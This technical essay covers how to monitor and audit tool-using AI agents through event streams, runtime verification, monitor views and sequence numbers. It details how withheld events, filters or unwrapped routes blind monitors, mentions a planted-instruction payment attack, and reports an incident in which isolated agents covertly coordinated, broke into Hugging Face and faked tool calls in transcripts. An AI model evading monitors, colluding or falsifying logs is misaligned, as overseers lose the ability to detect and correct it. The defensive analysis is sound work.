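Kafka guarantees a fixed order of events, known as a total order, within each partition but not between partitions. This matters for the firm's email rule if the service that issues grants publishes its approvals to a separate topic. The following sequence could then occur:

1. At 10:00:00.000, the purchasing manager approves the email to the supplier. The approval service sends grant `g-88` to agent 7,312's harness and publishes an approval event.
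2. At 10:00:00.400, the mail server accepts the email and the harness publishes `e-501`.
3. At 10:00:00.450, the monitor reads `e-501`, finds no approval and raises an alert.
4. At 10:00:02.000, the monitor, which had fallen behind on the approvals topic, reads the approval.

Agent 7,312 followed the rule, but the monitor reported a violation. Sorting the events by timestamp may not help, because the clocks of different machines disagree. If the approval service's clock is 600 milliseconds fast, the approval's timestamp is 10:00:00.600 and the email's is 10:00:00.400, so the email appears to have come first. An auditor reading the archive months later would make the same mistake.

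The firm could put approvals and emails in one topic and key both by the agent's identifier, so that each agent's events share a partition. However, a partition keeps events in the order the lead machine stored them, which may differ from the order in which they happened. The approval event could wait in the approval service's memory while the grant goes straight to the harness, and the email event would then be stored first. To prevent this, the approval service has to wait for the broker to acknowledge the approval event before it releases the grant. Each approval then takes perhaps 10 milliseconds longer, and nobody can approve anything while the broker is down.

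Another approach is to record causal order. One event happened before another in this sense if the same process produced both in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Two events with no such chain in either direction are concurrent. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed tracking this with counters instead of clocks. Each process adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message carrying the value *m* updates its own counter *L*:

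$$L \leftarrow \max(L, m) + 1$$

If one event happened before another, its Lamport value is always lower. The reverse does not hold, since a lower value can also belong to a concurrent event. A vector clock removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate counter for every process. On receiving a message, a process takes the higher value for each counter and then adds one to its own. For two different events *a* and *b*, with vectors *V(a)* and *V(b)*,

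$$a \text{ happened before } b \iff V(a)_i \le V(b)_i \text{ for every process } i$$

Suppose the approval service's counter is at 40 and the harness's is at 12, and the two have not yet exchanged any messages. The manager issues grant `g-88`, which reaches the harness, and then `g-89`, which has not reached the harness when the harness sends the email.

| Event | Lamport value | Vector (approval service, harness) |
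| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager issues `g-88` | 41 | (41, 0) |
| Manager issues `g-89` | 42 | (42, 0) |
| Harness receives `g-88` | 42 | (41, 13) |
| Harness sends the email | 43 | (41, 14) |

Both grants have lower Lamport values than the email, so those values alone can't show whether the harness had `g-89` when it sent the email, but the vectors can. Neither number in `g-88`'s vector is higher than the email's, so `g-88` came first. In `g-89`'s vector, one number is higher than the email's and the other is lower, so `g-89` and the email are concurrent, and the harness could not have relied on `g-89`. This would matter if someone issued `g-89` to cover an email that had already been sent.

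Vector clocks add a lot of data to each event when the population of agents is large. With 20,000 harnesses and eight bytes per counter, each event would carry 160 KB of counters, or 80 times the size of a 2 KB event. For the email rule, writing the grant's identifier into the email event takes much less space. The monitor can then look for that specific approval and treat the email as undecided until it arrives. Identifiers cover only the connections that the programmers anticipated, while a vector clock also captures others, as long as they pass through messages that carry the counters. Neither method would record an approval that the manager gave by telephone.

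### Between the action and its record

The guarantees so far cover an event only after the harness publishes it. If the harness sends an email before publishing the corresponding event, a crash in between can leave the email with no event. If it publishes first, a crash can leave an event for an email that it never sent.

The harness can reduce the ambiguity by publishing an intent event, waiting for the broker to acknowledge it, sending the email, and then publishing an outcome event.

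| Moment of the crash | Email sent? | Events on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the intent event | no | none |
| After the intent event, before the email | no | intent only |
| After the email, before the outcome event | yes | intent only |
| After the outcome event | yes | intent and outcome |

An auditor now knows that something may have happened, but cannot distinguish the two middle rows because they leave identical records. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this "the interval that cannot be closed". In Jarmak's recovery procedure, a replacement process reads the unfinished intent and repeats the operation under its original identity. The outside system then has to return the earlier result, arrive at the same final state or force someone to reconcile the two attempts. Some payment services accept an identity with each request and will not charge a customer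 twice for the same one, but an ordinary mail server would generally deliver the second copy. As after a lost acknowledgement, the restarted harness can therefore either send the email again and risk delivering two copies, or not send it and risk delivering none.

Crashes between an action and the broker's acknowledgement of its outcome event are probably rare. Suppose each of the 20,000 harnesses crashes at a random moment once every 30 days, each agent takes 30 actions an hour, and the broker acknowledges each outcome event 10 milliseconds after the action. About 20 actions a year would then have no outcome event. If events wait in the harness's memory for a full second, the number rises to about 2,000. The firm can therefore greatly reduce the problem by publishing outcome events promptly, and can then check the unmatched intents against the mail server's own records.

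### The outbox pattern

Some actions change only the firm's own data. For example, when the supplier replies with a new delivery date, agent 7,312 enters it in the firm's order database. The order service, the producer here, has to both update the database and publish an event. arc42's *transactional outbox* calls this the dual-write problem. A crash between the two writes can lose the event or leave a "ghost event" for a change that the database later undid.

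The outbox pattern solves this with a second table in the same database:

1. The order service opens a database transaction, changes the delivery date and adds a row containing the event to the outbox table.
2. It commits the transaction. The database then keeps both changes or, if something fails, neither.
3. A separate program, the relay, finds the new row by polling the table or by reading the database's log of committed changes.
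4. The relay publishes the event to the broker and marks the row as sent.

If the broker is down, the row stays in the table. The row also survives a crash of the order service, which would erase an event held only in the service's memory. If the relay crashes after publishing the event but before marking the row, it publishes the event again when it restarts. The outbox therefore provides at-least-once delivery, and subscribers still need the event's identifier to remove duplicates.

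The firm might try the same approach for emails, with the harness writing each email to an outbox table and a relay sending it. The request to send the email would then always agree with the firm's other data. However, the relay would have to contact the mail server and then mark the row as sent, and it could crash between those steps, so the gap would only move from the harness to the relay.

Two-phase commit ensures that a database and a broker either both complete their changes or both cancel them. In the first phase, each system prepares its change and confirms that it can still complete or cancel it. In the second, a coordinator decides which they will all do. The Apache Kafka project has accepted a proposal to let Kafka take part. The application would prepare its Kafka transaction and store that transaction's identity in the database along with the new data. After a crash, it would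 look up the identity and complete or cancel the Kafka transaction to match the database.

Two-phase commit works only if every participant can hold a change in a prepared but uncommitted state, even through a crash. An ordinary mail server can't do this. Once it has accepted an email for delivery, the harness can't rely on cancelling it, and the supplier may have read it before the coordinator decides whether to commit. The harness also can't rely on undoing a shell command that has already run or an order that another company has already shipped. Better messaging software at the firm can't fix this, because the outside system would have to support the prepared state.

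### What the guarantees assume

For a given email, let *A* mean that the agent sent it, *P* that the harness handed an accurate event about it to the broker and received an acknowledgement, and *D* that the monitor processed that event. A well-configured system provides

$$P \Rightarrow D$$

as long as at least one in-sync replica survives, the monitor reads the event before the broker deletes it, and the monitor saves its position only after checking. The broker's machines also have to work as designed, since Apache Kafka handles crashes but not Byzantine faults.

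To check that no email went out without approval, the firm needs *A* ⇒ *D*, which in turn requires *A* ⇒ *P*. Whether *A* ⇒ *P* holds depends on the harness, which could withhold the event, publish it a day late, record the wrong recipient or publish conflicting versions. All of Kafka's guarantees about the events it received would still hold. Kafka's sequence numbers would not reveal a withheld event either, because the producer numbers only the events it publishes.

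## Checking rules against the event stream

When an event reaches the monitor, the monitor has to work out whether the firm's rule still holds. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that deals with this task. A program takes the sequence of events from a running system, known as a trace, and checks it against a rule in a formal language. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical rule for agents: an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object. The firm's email rule has this form. For an external email that cites grant *g*, the rule is

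$$\text{sent}(g) \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(g)$$

where **O**, read as "once", means that the approval occurred at this point in the trace or earlier.

To check the rule, the monitor keeps a set of approved grants. It adds `g-88` when it reads the approval event, and looks for `g-88` in the set when it reads the email event `e-501`. If the monitor checked each event separately, it could confirm only that the email's grant field wasn't empty, so an invented identifier would pass. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes the same objection to guardrails that inspect one call or message at a time, because they cannot express a property of a whole trace.

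The same rule can run on live events, when the check can still stop an email, or later on an archive. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one specification language for both, which would let the firm's auditor apply exactly the rule that the live monitor applied.

### One email, two monitors

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, a Python package that connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent. Suppose the firm adds a second monitor, which looks for customer data in outgoing emails. With AgenticRV, agent 7,312's email would go through these steps:

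1. An adapter for the agent's framework or protocol intercepts the call to `send_email` and holds it. AgenticRV has adapters for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and for two protocols: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents delegate tasks to one another.
2. The adapter creates a canonical event. Its outer fields (identifier, source, kind, time and data) are the same for every framework.
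3. Each monitor receives its own view of the event. A projection selects the fields that the monitor may see, and an abstraction converts them into the form that it accepts. The approval monitor gets the grant identifier and a flag for external recipients, while the customer-data monitor gets the body of the email.
4. Each monitor returns a verdict in its own vocabulary. The software translates it into permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
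5. A decision manager combines the verdicts under the firm's policy, for example by blocking the email if either monitor rejects it. The adapter then sends or suppresses the email, and the software records the outcome as another event.

The translation in step 4 lets the firm replace one monitor with another without rewriting its policy. The replacement has to give the same translated responses, including timeouts. Even a better monitor will lead to different decisions if it sometimes answers too late.

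### Reporting an action or holding it

Ferrando distinguishes an observation event, which only reports activity, from a decision event, which the adapter emits while it holds the action and waits for the monitors to rule on it. An event can come before the action and still be only an observation. For example, a harness that publishes an intent event before sending an email waits for the broker to store the event, but no monitor decides during that wait whether to allow the email. AgenticRV's MCP adapter also has a passive mode, in which it reports each request before the request leaves but cannot stop it.

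The adapters can hold guarded tool calls, MCP requests and outgoing A2A messages, but they can only observe model outputs, results and status updates from remote agents.

Ferrando proves that every completed action obeys the rule under four conditions:

- Every action passes through an adapter that can hold it.
- Decisions and actions happen one at a time.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every forbidden action.
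- The adapter blocks the action whenever a monitor rejects it or fails.

The first condition fails if agent 7,312 can send its email through a shell command that no adapter wraps. The last condition means that if the approval monitor crashes, 20,000 agents have to stop sending external emails until it restarts. The firm could let emails through during the outage, a policy known as fail-open, but the proof would then no longer apply.

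Blocked attempts can also cause a monitor to reject later requests that should be allowed. Suppose agent 7,312 requests an email without a grant, the monitor blocks it, the manager issues a grant and the agent tries again. If the rule is that no agent has ever *requested* an unapproved email, the first attempt broke it permanently, so the monitor will reject the second request too. Ferrando proposes that the monitor check only whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far, while a separate audit monitor records the earlier violation. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection would be a mistake, because it might also erase the fact that a manager had revoked a grant.

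### Two monitors on a test workflow

Ferrando tested the package on an agent that handles computer failures. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the system's state to return to), applies a repair and sends a report outside the organisation. One monitor used Reelay, an existing tool for checking rules about time and order. This monitor allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three, and it allowed a report only if the application had marked it as free of secrets. The other monitor was a short program that compared the report's destination with a list and searched the text for one string that stood in for a secret.

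Seven scripted sequences of actions produced 34 tool decisions for each combination of monitors. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe.

| Monitors switched on | Safe requests stopped | Unsafe requests that went through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 of 28 | 6 of 6 |
| Just Reelay | 0 of 28 | 2 of 6 |
| Just the report monitor | 0 of 28 | 2 of 6 |
| Reelay and the report monitor together | 0 of 28 | 0 of 6 |

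Used alone, Reelay missed a report sent to a forbidden destination and a report that contained a secret but that the application had wrongly marked as clean. In the second case, Reelay applied its rule correctly to false input. The report monitor caught both but missed two repairs, one with no approval and one whose approval was too old, because it had no access to past events.

These results show that two quite different monitors can control the same agent together. They are weak evidence of how often such monitors would stop a real agent, because Ferrando wrote the sequences, decided which requests were unsafe, and used no language model in the test. Four more runs, one for each scenario, used a small Llama model, but Ferrando presents them as illustrations. The guarantees also assume that the adapters, event delivery, the policy and the monitors' code are correct, and that one central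 layer passes events to each monitor in order. The firm's Kafka topics would provide that order only within a partition.

### What a monitor's view must keep

A narrow view protects private data and saves work, but it may leave out something the rule depends on. Ferrando states exactly when a view is sufficient. Let *τ* and *τ′* be any two histories that could occur, let *obs* be the monitor's view of a history, and let *b* be the correct answer to the question that the rule asks. The view is sufficient if

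$$obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \implies b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

A monitor can check a rule correctly only if any two histories that look the same to it have the same correct answer. Otherwise, no monitor with that view can be right about both, whatever its program. It can reject every action that might break the rule, but it will then block some safe actions too.

A second test showed how a monitor can fail when its view is insufficient. The agent received approvals through LangGraph and sent reports through MCP, and each report needed an approval for its own incident. In one sequence, someone approved incident A and the agent then tried to send a report about incident B. The monitor rejected the report when the view included the incident identifiers. When Ferrando erased only the identifiers, the monitor let the report through, because the approval and report now looked the same as a legitimate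 sequence for incident A.

That was one of six unsafe requests in the test. The monitors blocked the other five, which either had no approval or failed the check on destination and content. When Ferrando restored the identifiers but removed the LangGraph events, the monitor no longer received any approvals, so it executed no unsafe requests but also blocked both of the safe ones.

OpenTelemetry's default record fails this test for the firm's email rule because an unapproved email to a colleague looks the same in it as one to a supplier. Two histories can also look the same if the harness withholds an event.

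Filters can also distort a rule that counts steps. Reelay counted only the events it received toward its six-step limit. If a filter dropped one event after an approval, an approval seven steps old would look six steps old, and the monitor would permit a repair it should reject. A programmer who filters out a noisy category of events to save processing time could therefore loosen a safety rule without editing it.

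AgenticRV checks that a monitor's configuration has the right structure, but not that the view is sufficient, so someone has to work out what each rule depends on. In the test workflow, connecting Reelay meant listing 17 fields to include and four to exclude, then writing 57 lines of code for the abstraction, 15 to classify reports and 76 to run Reelay. A firm with fifty rules would have a fair amount of such code to review, and would need to review it again whenever an adapter or filter changed.

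### How long the checks take

Ferrando timed the package on a laptop, using monitors that answered immediately. The measurements therefore include the time taken by the framework around a monitor, but not the time taken by the monitor itself.

| Operation | Mean time |
| --- | --- |
| Guarded tool call, no monitor | 0.30 ms |
| Guarded tool call, one monitor | 0.57 ms |
| Guarded tool call, eight monitors | 1.17 ms |
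| One-step LangGraph run without AgenticRV | 0.22 ms |
| The same run with AgenticRV and one monitor | 1.33 ms |

The last two rows amount to a sixfold slowdown, but only because the run did almost no work. An extra millisecond would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model. At the firm's 600,000 actions an hour, guarded calls with one monitor would take a little under six minutes of processing time each hour across all 20,000 agents.

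Large events add more delay. With a payload of 256 KiB, passing only the header to a monitor added 0.13 milliseconds compared with an event the monitor had not subscribed to, and passing the whole event added 0.25 milliseconds. Writing each event to an audit file took less than 0.1 milliseconds, though the test did not force the data onto the disk.

The figures leave out three sources of overhead that the firm would face: Reelay's own computation, communication with monitors on other machines, and handling many requests at once. Reaching a monitor over a network could easily take longer than running the whole framework.

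### When every agent stays within its limit

Suppose the firm lets each agent pay up to 100 dollars without approval. One afternoon, 300 agents each pay 90 dollars to the same account, perhaps because they all read a supplier's web page where an attacker had planted instructions. The account receives 27,000 dollars. A monitor that checks each agent's payments against the limit correctly returns "permit" for all 300.

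*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves the general point with an example from lending. Several agents score loan applicants and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger for people with a short credit history. Each agent's monitor checks that applicants with the same final score get the same decision. If a loan requires a score of 600 and two applicants both deserve 620, the one with a long history might lose 10 points and get the loan with 610, while the one with a short history loses 30 and is refused with 590. Every agent passes its check on every decision, yet people with short histories get fewer loans than equally creditworthy people with long ones. A bank can see this only by comparing approval rates across all its agents.

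For the payments, the firm needs a rule about the account that receives the money. It might set a limit of 10,000 dollars a day for any account *r* that nobody has reviewed:

$$\sum_{\substack{e \,:\, \text{recipient}(e)=r \\ t-24\text{h} \,<\, \text{time}(e) \,\le\, t}} \text{amount}(e) \;\le\; 10{,}000$$

The simplest temporal logics cannot express this because they use only statements that are true or false at each step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes the same problem with rates over a rolling window, which require a logic with aggregation or a language that computes with numbers.

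The monitor also has to group events by recipient. Suppose the payments topic has 12 partitions and the firm uses the agent's identifier as the key. Each partition then holds events from about 25 of the 300 agents, so the process that reads it receives records of around 2,250 dollars going to the account, far below the limit. It would receive the same records whether or not the other 275 agents paid the account. Its view is insufficient in Ferrando's sense, so a better rule inside the process would not help.

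If the key is the recipient's account, one process receives all 300 payments. The total reaches 9,990 dollars with the 111th and would pass the limit with the 112th. A monitor that can hold payments blocks the 112th and all later ones, which saves 17,010 dollars. The firm can instead keep the agent as the key, have each of the 12 processes publish its subtotal for every account, and have another process add them up. This design avoids storing the payments twice, but the subtotals arrive a little later than the payments, so it suits alerts better than blocking.

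Blocking can also fail when many payments are requested at once. If 300 requests arrive within the same second and the monitor compares each with the total of completed payments, which is still zero, it will permit them all. This is why Ferrando's proof requires decisions and actions to happen one at a time. A practical monitor would add each amount to the total as soon as it permits the payment, and subtract it if the payment fails. Ferrando's experiments used requests in sequence, so they did not test this case.

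An attacker who knows the rule can use three accounts and take 9,000 dollars through each. The firm could then group payments by account owner, bank, or the web page the agents had read beforehand, but each grouping catches only the patterns that somebody thought of. A fixed limit also produces false alarms, since a courier company might legitimately receive hundreds of small payments a day.

Comparing the population's behaviour with what is normal for it might deal with both problems. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a family of such measures, including

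$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{JS}(P_{\text{observed}} \,\|\, P_{\text{expected}})}{\log 2}$$

where *D*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *M*₂ is 1 when behaviour matches expectations exactly and 0 when the two have nothing in common. In one simulation, which they constructed for the purpose, a monitor of this kind raised an alarm earlier than one that waited for a forbidden outcome.

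It would do poorly on the 300 payments. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 payments that day, the expected distribution is the usual share of payments to each account, and only these 300 depart from it. *M*₂ then falls from 1 to about 0.985, and ordinary day-to-day variation could easily move it that much. Comparing each account separately would work better, because 300 payments to an account that has never received any would stand out.

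De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present their whole design as a hypothesis to test, and it depends on three conditions. Important actions must pass through points where the firm can enforce a policy, the firm must be able to state the collective rule as a statistic with a threshold, and the monitor must be quick and accurate enough for someone to intervene before serious harm. The payments rule easily meets the second condition, but a rule against agents working together for a forbidden purpose is much harder to express as a statistic.

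Each company also sees only its own agents' events. If the 300 agents belonged to 30 companies with ten agents each, every company would see only 900 dollars leave. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a "population-scale monitoring gap" and argue that only shared monitoring can close it.

### The message board at OpenAI

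In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had not intended the agents to leave their test environment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

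OpenAI had the full text of these exchanges from the start, because the agents left their messages on an internal OpenAI server that supplied them with software packages. A copy OpenAI made on 20 July contained about 1.2 million message entries, from which Wijk and colleagues reconstructed about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. OpenAI also had a transcript of each agent's run, including its reasoning.

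People at OpenAI had noticed earlier message boards on the same service. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | Who looked | What they saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | an internal team | an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | security responders, after an alert about network scanning | a test in which agents used the package server as a message board | on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
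| 5 July | security responders, after the server failed | signs that someone had taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI took it offline, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | security responders, after an alert about unusual account activity | evidence that linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
| 29 July to 16 August | the three outside investigators, over six days on site | the copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts | they published their findings on 26 August |

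OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The agents started a new board on 8 July. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

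The three security alerts were triggered by network scanning, a failed server and unusual account activity, not by a rule about agents communicating. Such a rule would have needed to group events by location, much as the payments rule groups them by recipient. An agent could post a message with only the permissions it needed to install software, so a monitor that checked one agent at a time would have found little more than a few odd directories. Grouping the events by location would have shown more than 50 supposedly isolated agents posting over a thousand messages to the same place within hours of the first message. That was more than two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

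This rule is easy to write in hindsight. Many agents used the package server legitimately, and the part that held the message board contained about 20 million files and directories, so a crude version of the rule would have raised many false alarms. Another alert might also have changed little, because the responders of 27 June had already identified the board and let the test continue.

OpenAI has since put more weight on monitoring its agents' reasoning, which it had mostly done for internal coding and much less for research. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company revised the system after studying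 this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

Nobody could have read all the records in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading and checked samples by hand. The agents used roughly 400,000 dollars in computing credits. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

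The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and most lacked small parts of the agent's activity, often because its software environment had restarted. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command when another had run. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they might have missed more careful ones. OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators.

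## Withheld events

A monitor's program runs only when an event arrives. If agent 7,312's harness publishes nothing about an email, the program does not run and nobody gets an alert. A remote procedure call is safer here, because the caller is waiting for an answer and can report an error if none comes. A subscriber is decoupled from the publishers and is not waiting for any particular event. Even a list of publishers would not show how many emails an agent was going to send, so an hour without email events from agent 7,312 may only mean that there was little purchasing to do.

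The firm's email rule restricts only the emails that a harness reports, so a harness that reports none complies with it. That harness would have a better record than one that reported all of its emails, including a single email that broke the rule.

Some rules can detect a missing event because another event implies that it should exist. For example, an intent event with no outcome event is a sign that something went wrong. But a harness can withhold both. The grant log doesn't help much either, since a grant without an email may be a permission that the agent never used. An unapproved email has no grant at all, so the emails that break the rule leave the fewest traces in the other events.

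### Two histories with the same records

Suppose the firm claims that every external email last quarter had an approved grant. The auditor has the grant log and the archive of events that the harnesses published. In one history, agent 7,312 sent 400 external emails, each with a grant. In another, it sent the same 400 and one more without a grant, and its harness published no event for the extra one. The archive and the grant log are the same in both histories, so any fixed procedure will give the auditor the same answer in both. If the answer is that the claim holds, it is wrong about the second history.

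Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove a general version of this argument. Their model makes four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
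- If an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave the approval.
- A complete record holds every event of its kind from the period.

A "world" in this model is one possible history of the period, including its records. The auditor's rule reads some of the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Let *R(w)* be the records that the rule reads in world *w*, and let *C(w)* be the truth or falsity of the claim there. Lemma 1 is then

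$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \ \text{ and } \ C(w_1) \neq C(w_2) \implies \text{a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both}$$

The proof applies the reasoning behind Ferrando's condition for a monitor's view to a whole audit. The rule gets the same input in both worlds, so returning either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

Corollary 1, on omission, states that a sound rule never returns "supported" if every world could gain one more violating action without changing the independent records that the rule reads. In any world where the claim is already false, "supported" would be wrong. In any world where the claim is true, the proof adds a violating action that the audited party leaves out of its own records. The rule still reads the same records but the claim is now false, so Lemma 1 applies. A rule that reads only the producer's records always meets the corollary's condition,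 because it reads no independent record that could change.

Corollary 3 extends this to logs with cryptographic protection. Signatures and hash chains can expose changes to the entries in a log, but an omitted action never had an entry. The signed entries are the same whether or not the action happened, so they pass verification in both cases. A checkpoint of those entries held by an outside party doesn't help, for the same reason.

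The assumption that the audited party never invents an action makes the result stronger. Allowing invented actions would only add possible worlds, and a rule that cannot support the claim in the smaller set cannot support it in the larger one. The argument also holds if everyone is honest but the harness might drop an event by accident.

One objection is that the proof shows what is possible, not how likely it is. A harness that drops one event in a billion fails the proof's standard just as one that drops half of them does. Professional auditors rarely demand certainty; they take samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be to matter) out of their model. An auditor could reasonably conclude that unrecorded emails are rare, but would need evidence from outside the harness. If the auditor picks 3,000 emails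 at random from the mail server's records and finds an event for every one, the harnesses could still be omitting up to about one email in a thousand, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence that nearly all emails were recorded, but it does not establish that *no* email went out without approval.

### Refuting a claim and supporting it

The firm's claim that every email complied is a conjunction of one statement per email. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses a logic that suits such claims when messages to a monitor arrive late or never. In this logic, a statement can be true, false or unknown. A conjunction is false if any part is false, and unknown if no part is false but at least one is unknown. One known violation therefore makes the firm's claim false, however many other emails are unknown. If there is no known violation, a single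 unknown email leaves the claim unknown, even if a million others complied.

Basin and colleagues also prove that filling a gap in the monitor's data never reverses an earlier verdict of true or false, so an auditor who has found a violation can report it without waiting for the remaining records. However, this logic helps only with gaps that the monitor can detect. If a withheld event leaves no sign, the monitor will not mark anything as unknown.

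Zhao and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry for audits. If the records establish that the agent sent an email within the scope of the claim, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every world with those records. Refuting the claim therefore also requires a complete record, but of grants rather than emails. For some policies, a claim of compliance can be refuted without a complete record. If the policy banned emails to a certain address, for example, one authenticated record of a delivery there would be enough.

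The same point applies to live monitors. In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct even when an unreliable channel has altered the trace. For the email rule, if email events can go missing but approvals cannot, the monitor's report of a violation is trustworthy but its report of compliance is not. If approvals can go missing too, neither verdict is trustworthy, because a lost approval makes a legitimate email look like a violation. They also show that a verdict that is trustworthy under one alteration is trustworthy under any number. This standard therefore treats a channel that might lose one approval the same as one that might lose a thousand, although the second could give staff many more false alarms to deal with.

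### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case shows how to reason from records but is not evidence of how often such problems occur.

The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues first rewrite this as a claim an auditor can check. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and one grant may cover a batch of documents. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server writes the grant log, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through writes the delivery log.

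The agent's configuration allows it to email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it did in March, so the auditor cannot tell from it alone whether the claim is true. The auditor then looks at individual emails.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict on the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `tx-19` | The agent's log names a grant. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment. | complied |
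| `tx-23` | The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window but names no grant. The gateway recorded an external delivery, and the complete grant log has no grant for it. | violated the policy |
| `tx-31` | The agent's log names no grant. The firm lost the grant log for that hour while moving its storage. | undecidable |
| a fourth email | The gateway recorded a delivery from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry, and the server has no matching grant. | undecidable |

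Email `tx-23` is enough to contradict the claim about March. The confirmation does not change this, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy requires a grant from the server. For `tx-31`, the grant may have existed and been lost with the log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In one comparison, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent sent the fourth email by a route its log does not cover, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. If the agent sent the email, it broke the policy. If a person did, the email falls outside the claim. The valid signatures are consistent with all three explanations.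 Someone at the firm could also have rewritten and re-signed the whole chain, because no outside party holds a checkpoint of the log.

The auditor could settle the matter only if the gateway recorded which client program sent each email as well as which account. The independent record is still useful, because without it the auditor would have had a verified log of three emails and no reason to look for a fourth. Even if `tx-23` had never happened, the claim would be unsupported until the auditor matched every March delivery to a grant.

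### Who assigns the sequence number

A common safeguard is to number the events so that a missing number exposes a missing event. How well this works depends on which component assigns the numbers.

Suppose an agent sends three emails, and the harness numbers each email's event as it publishes it, starting at 311. If the network loses the second event, the monitor receives 311 and 313 and can tell that exactly one event is missing. If the harness never publishes the second event, the third email's event gets the number 312, and the monitor receives 311 and 312 with no gap.

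Now suppose all external email passes through a gateway outside the harness's control. The gateway numbers each email it accepts from the agent and returns the number, which the harness has to include in its event. The three emails get the numbers 501, 502 and 503. If the harness withholds the second event, it publishes only the events numbered 501 and 503, so the monitor can detect the gap. The harness could hide the gap by putting 502 on the third email's event, but a comparison with the gateway's log would expose the false number.

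| Component that assigns the number | The network loses the event before it reaches the broker | The harness never publishes the event | The harness never publishes the event and the email avoids the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broker, when it stores the event | no gap | no gap | no gap |
| Harness, when it publishes the event | gap | no gap | no gap |
| Gateway, when it accepts the email | gap | gap | no gap |

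Sequence numbers reveal only events lost after they are numbered, which is a reason to assign the numbers early, even in an uncompromised harness. If the harness numbers each tool call when the model proposes it, and a bug in the publishing code later drops the event, staff can find the gap. A compromised harness could still leave a call unnumbered, and no gap would appear.

The gateway should also keep a separate counter for each agent. If all 20,000 agents shared one counter, a monitor process reading one of the topic's 12 partitions would receive about a twelfth of the numbers and find gaps throughout the sequence.

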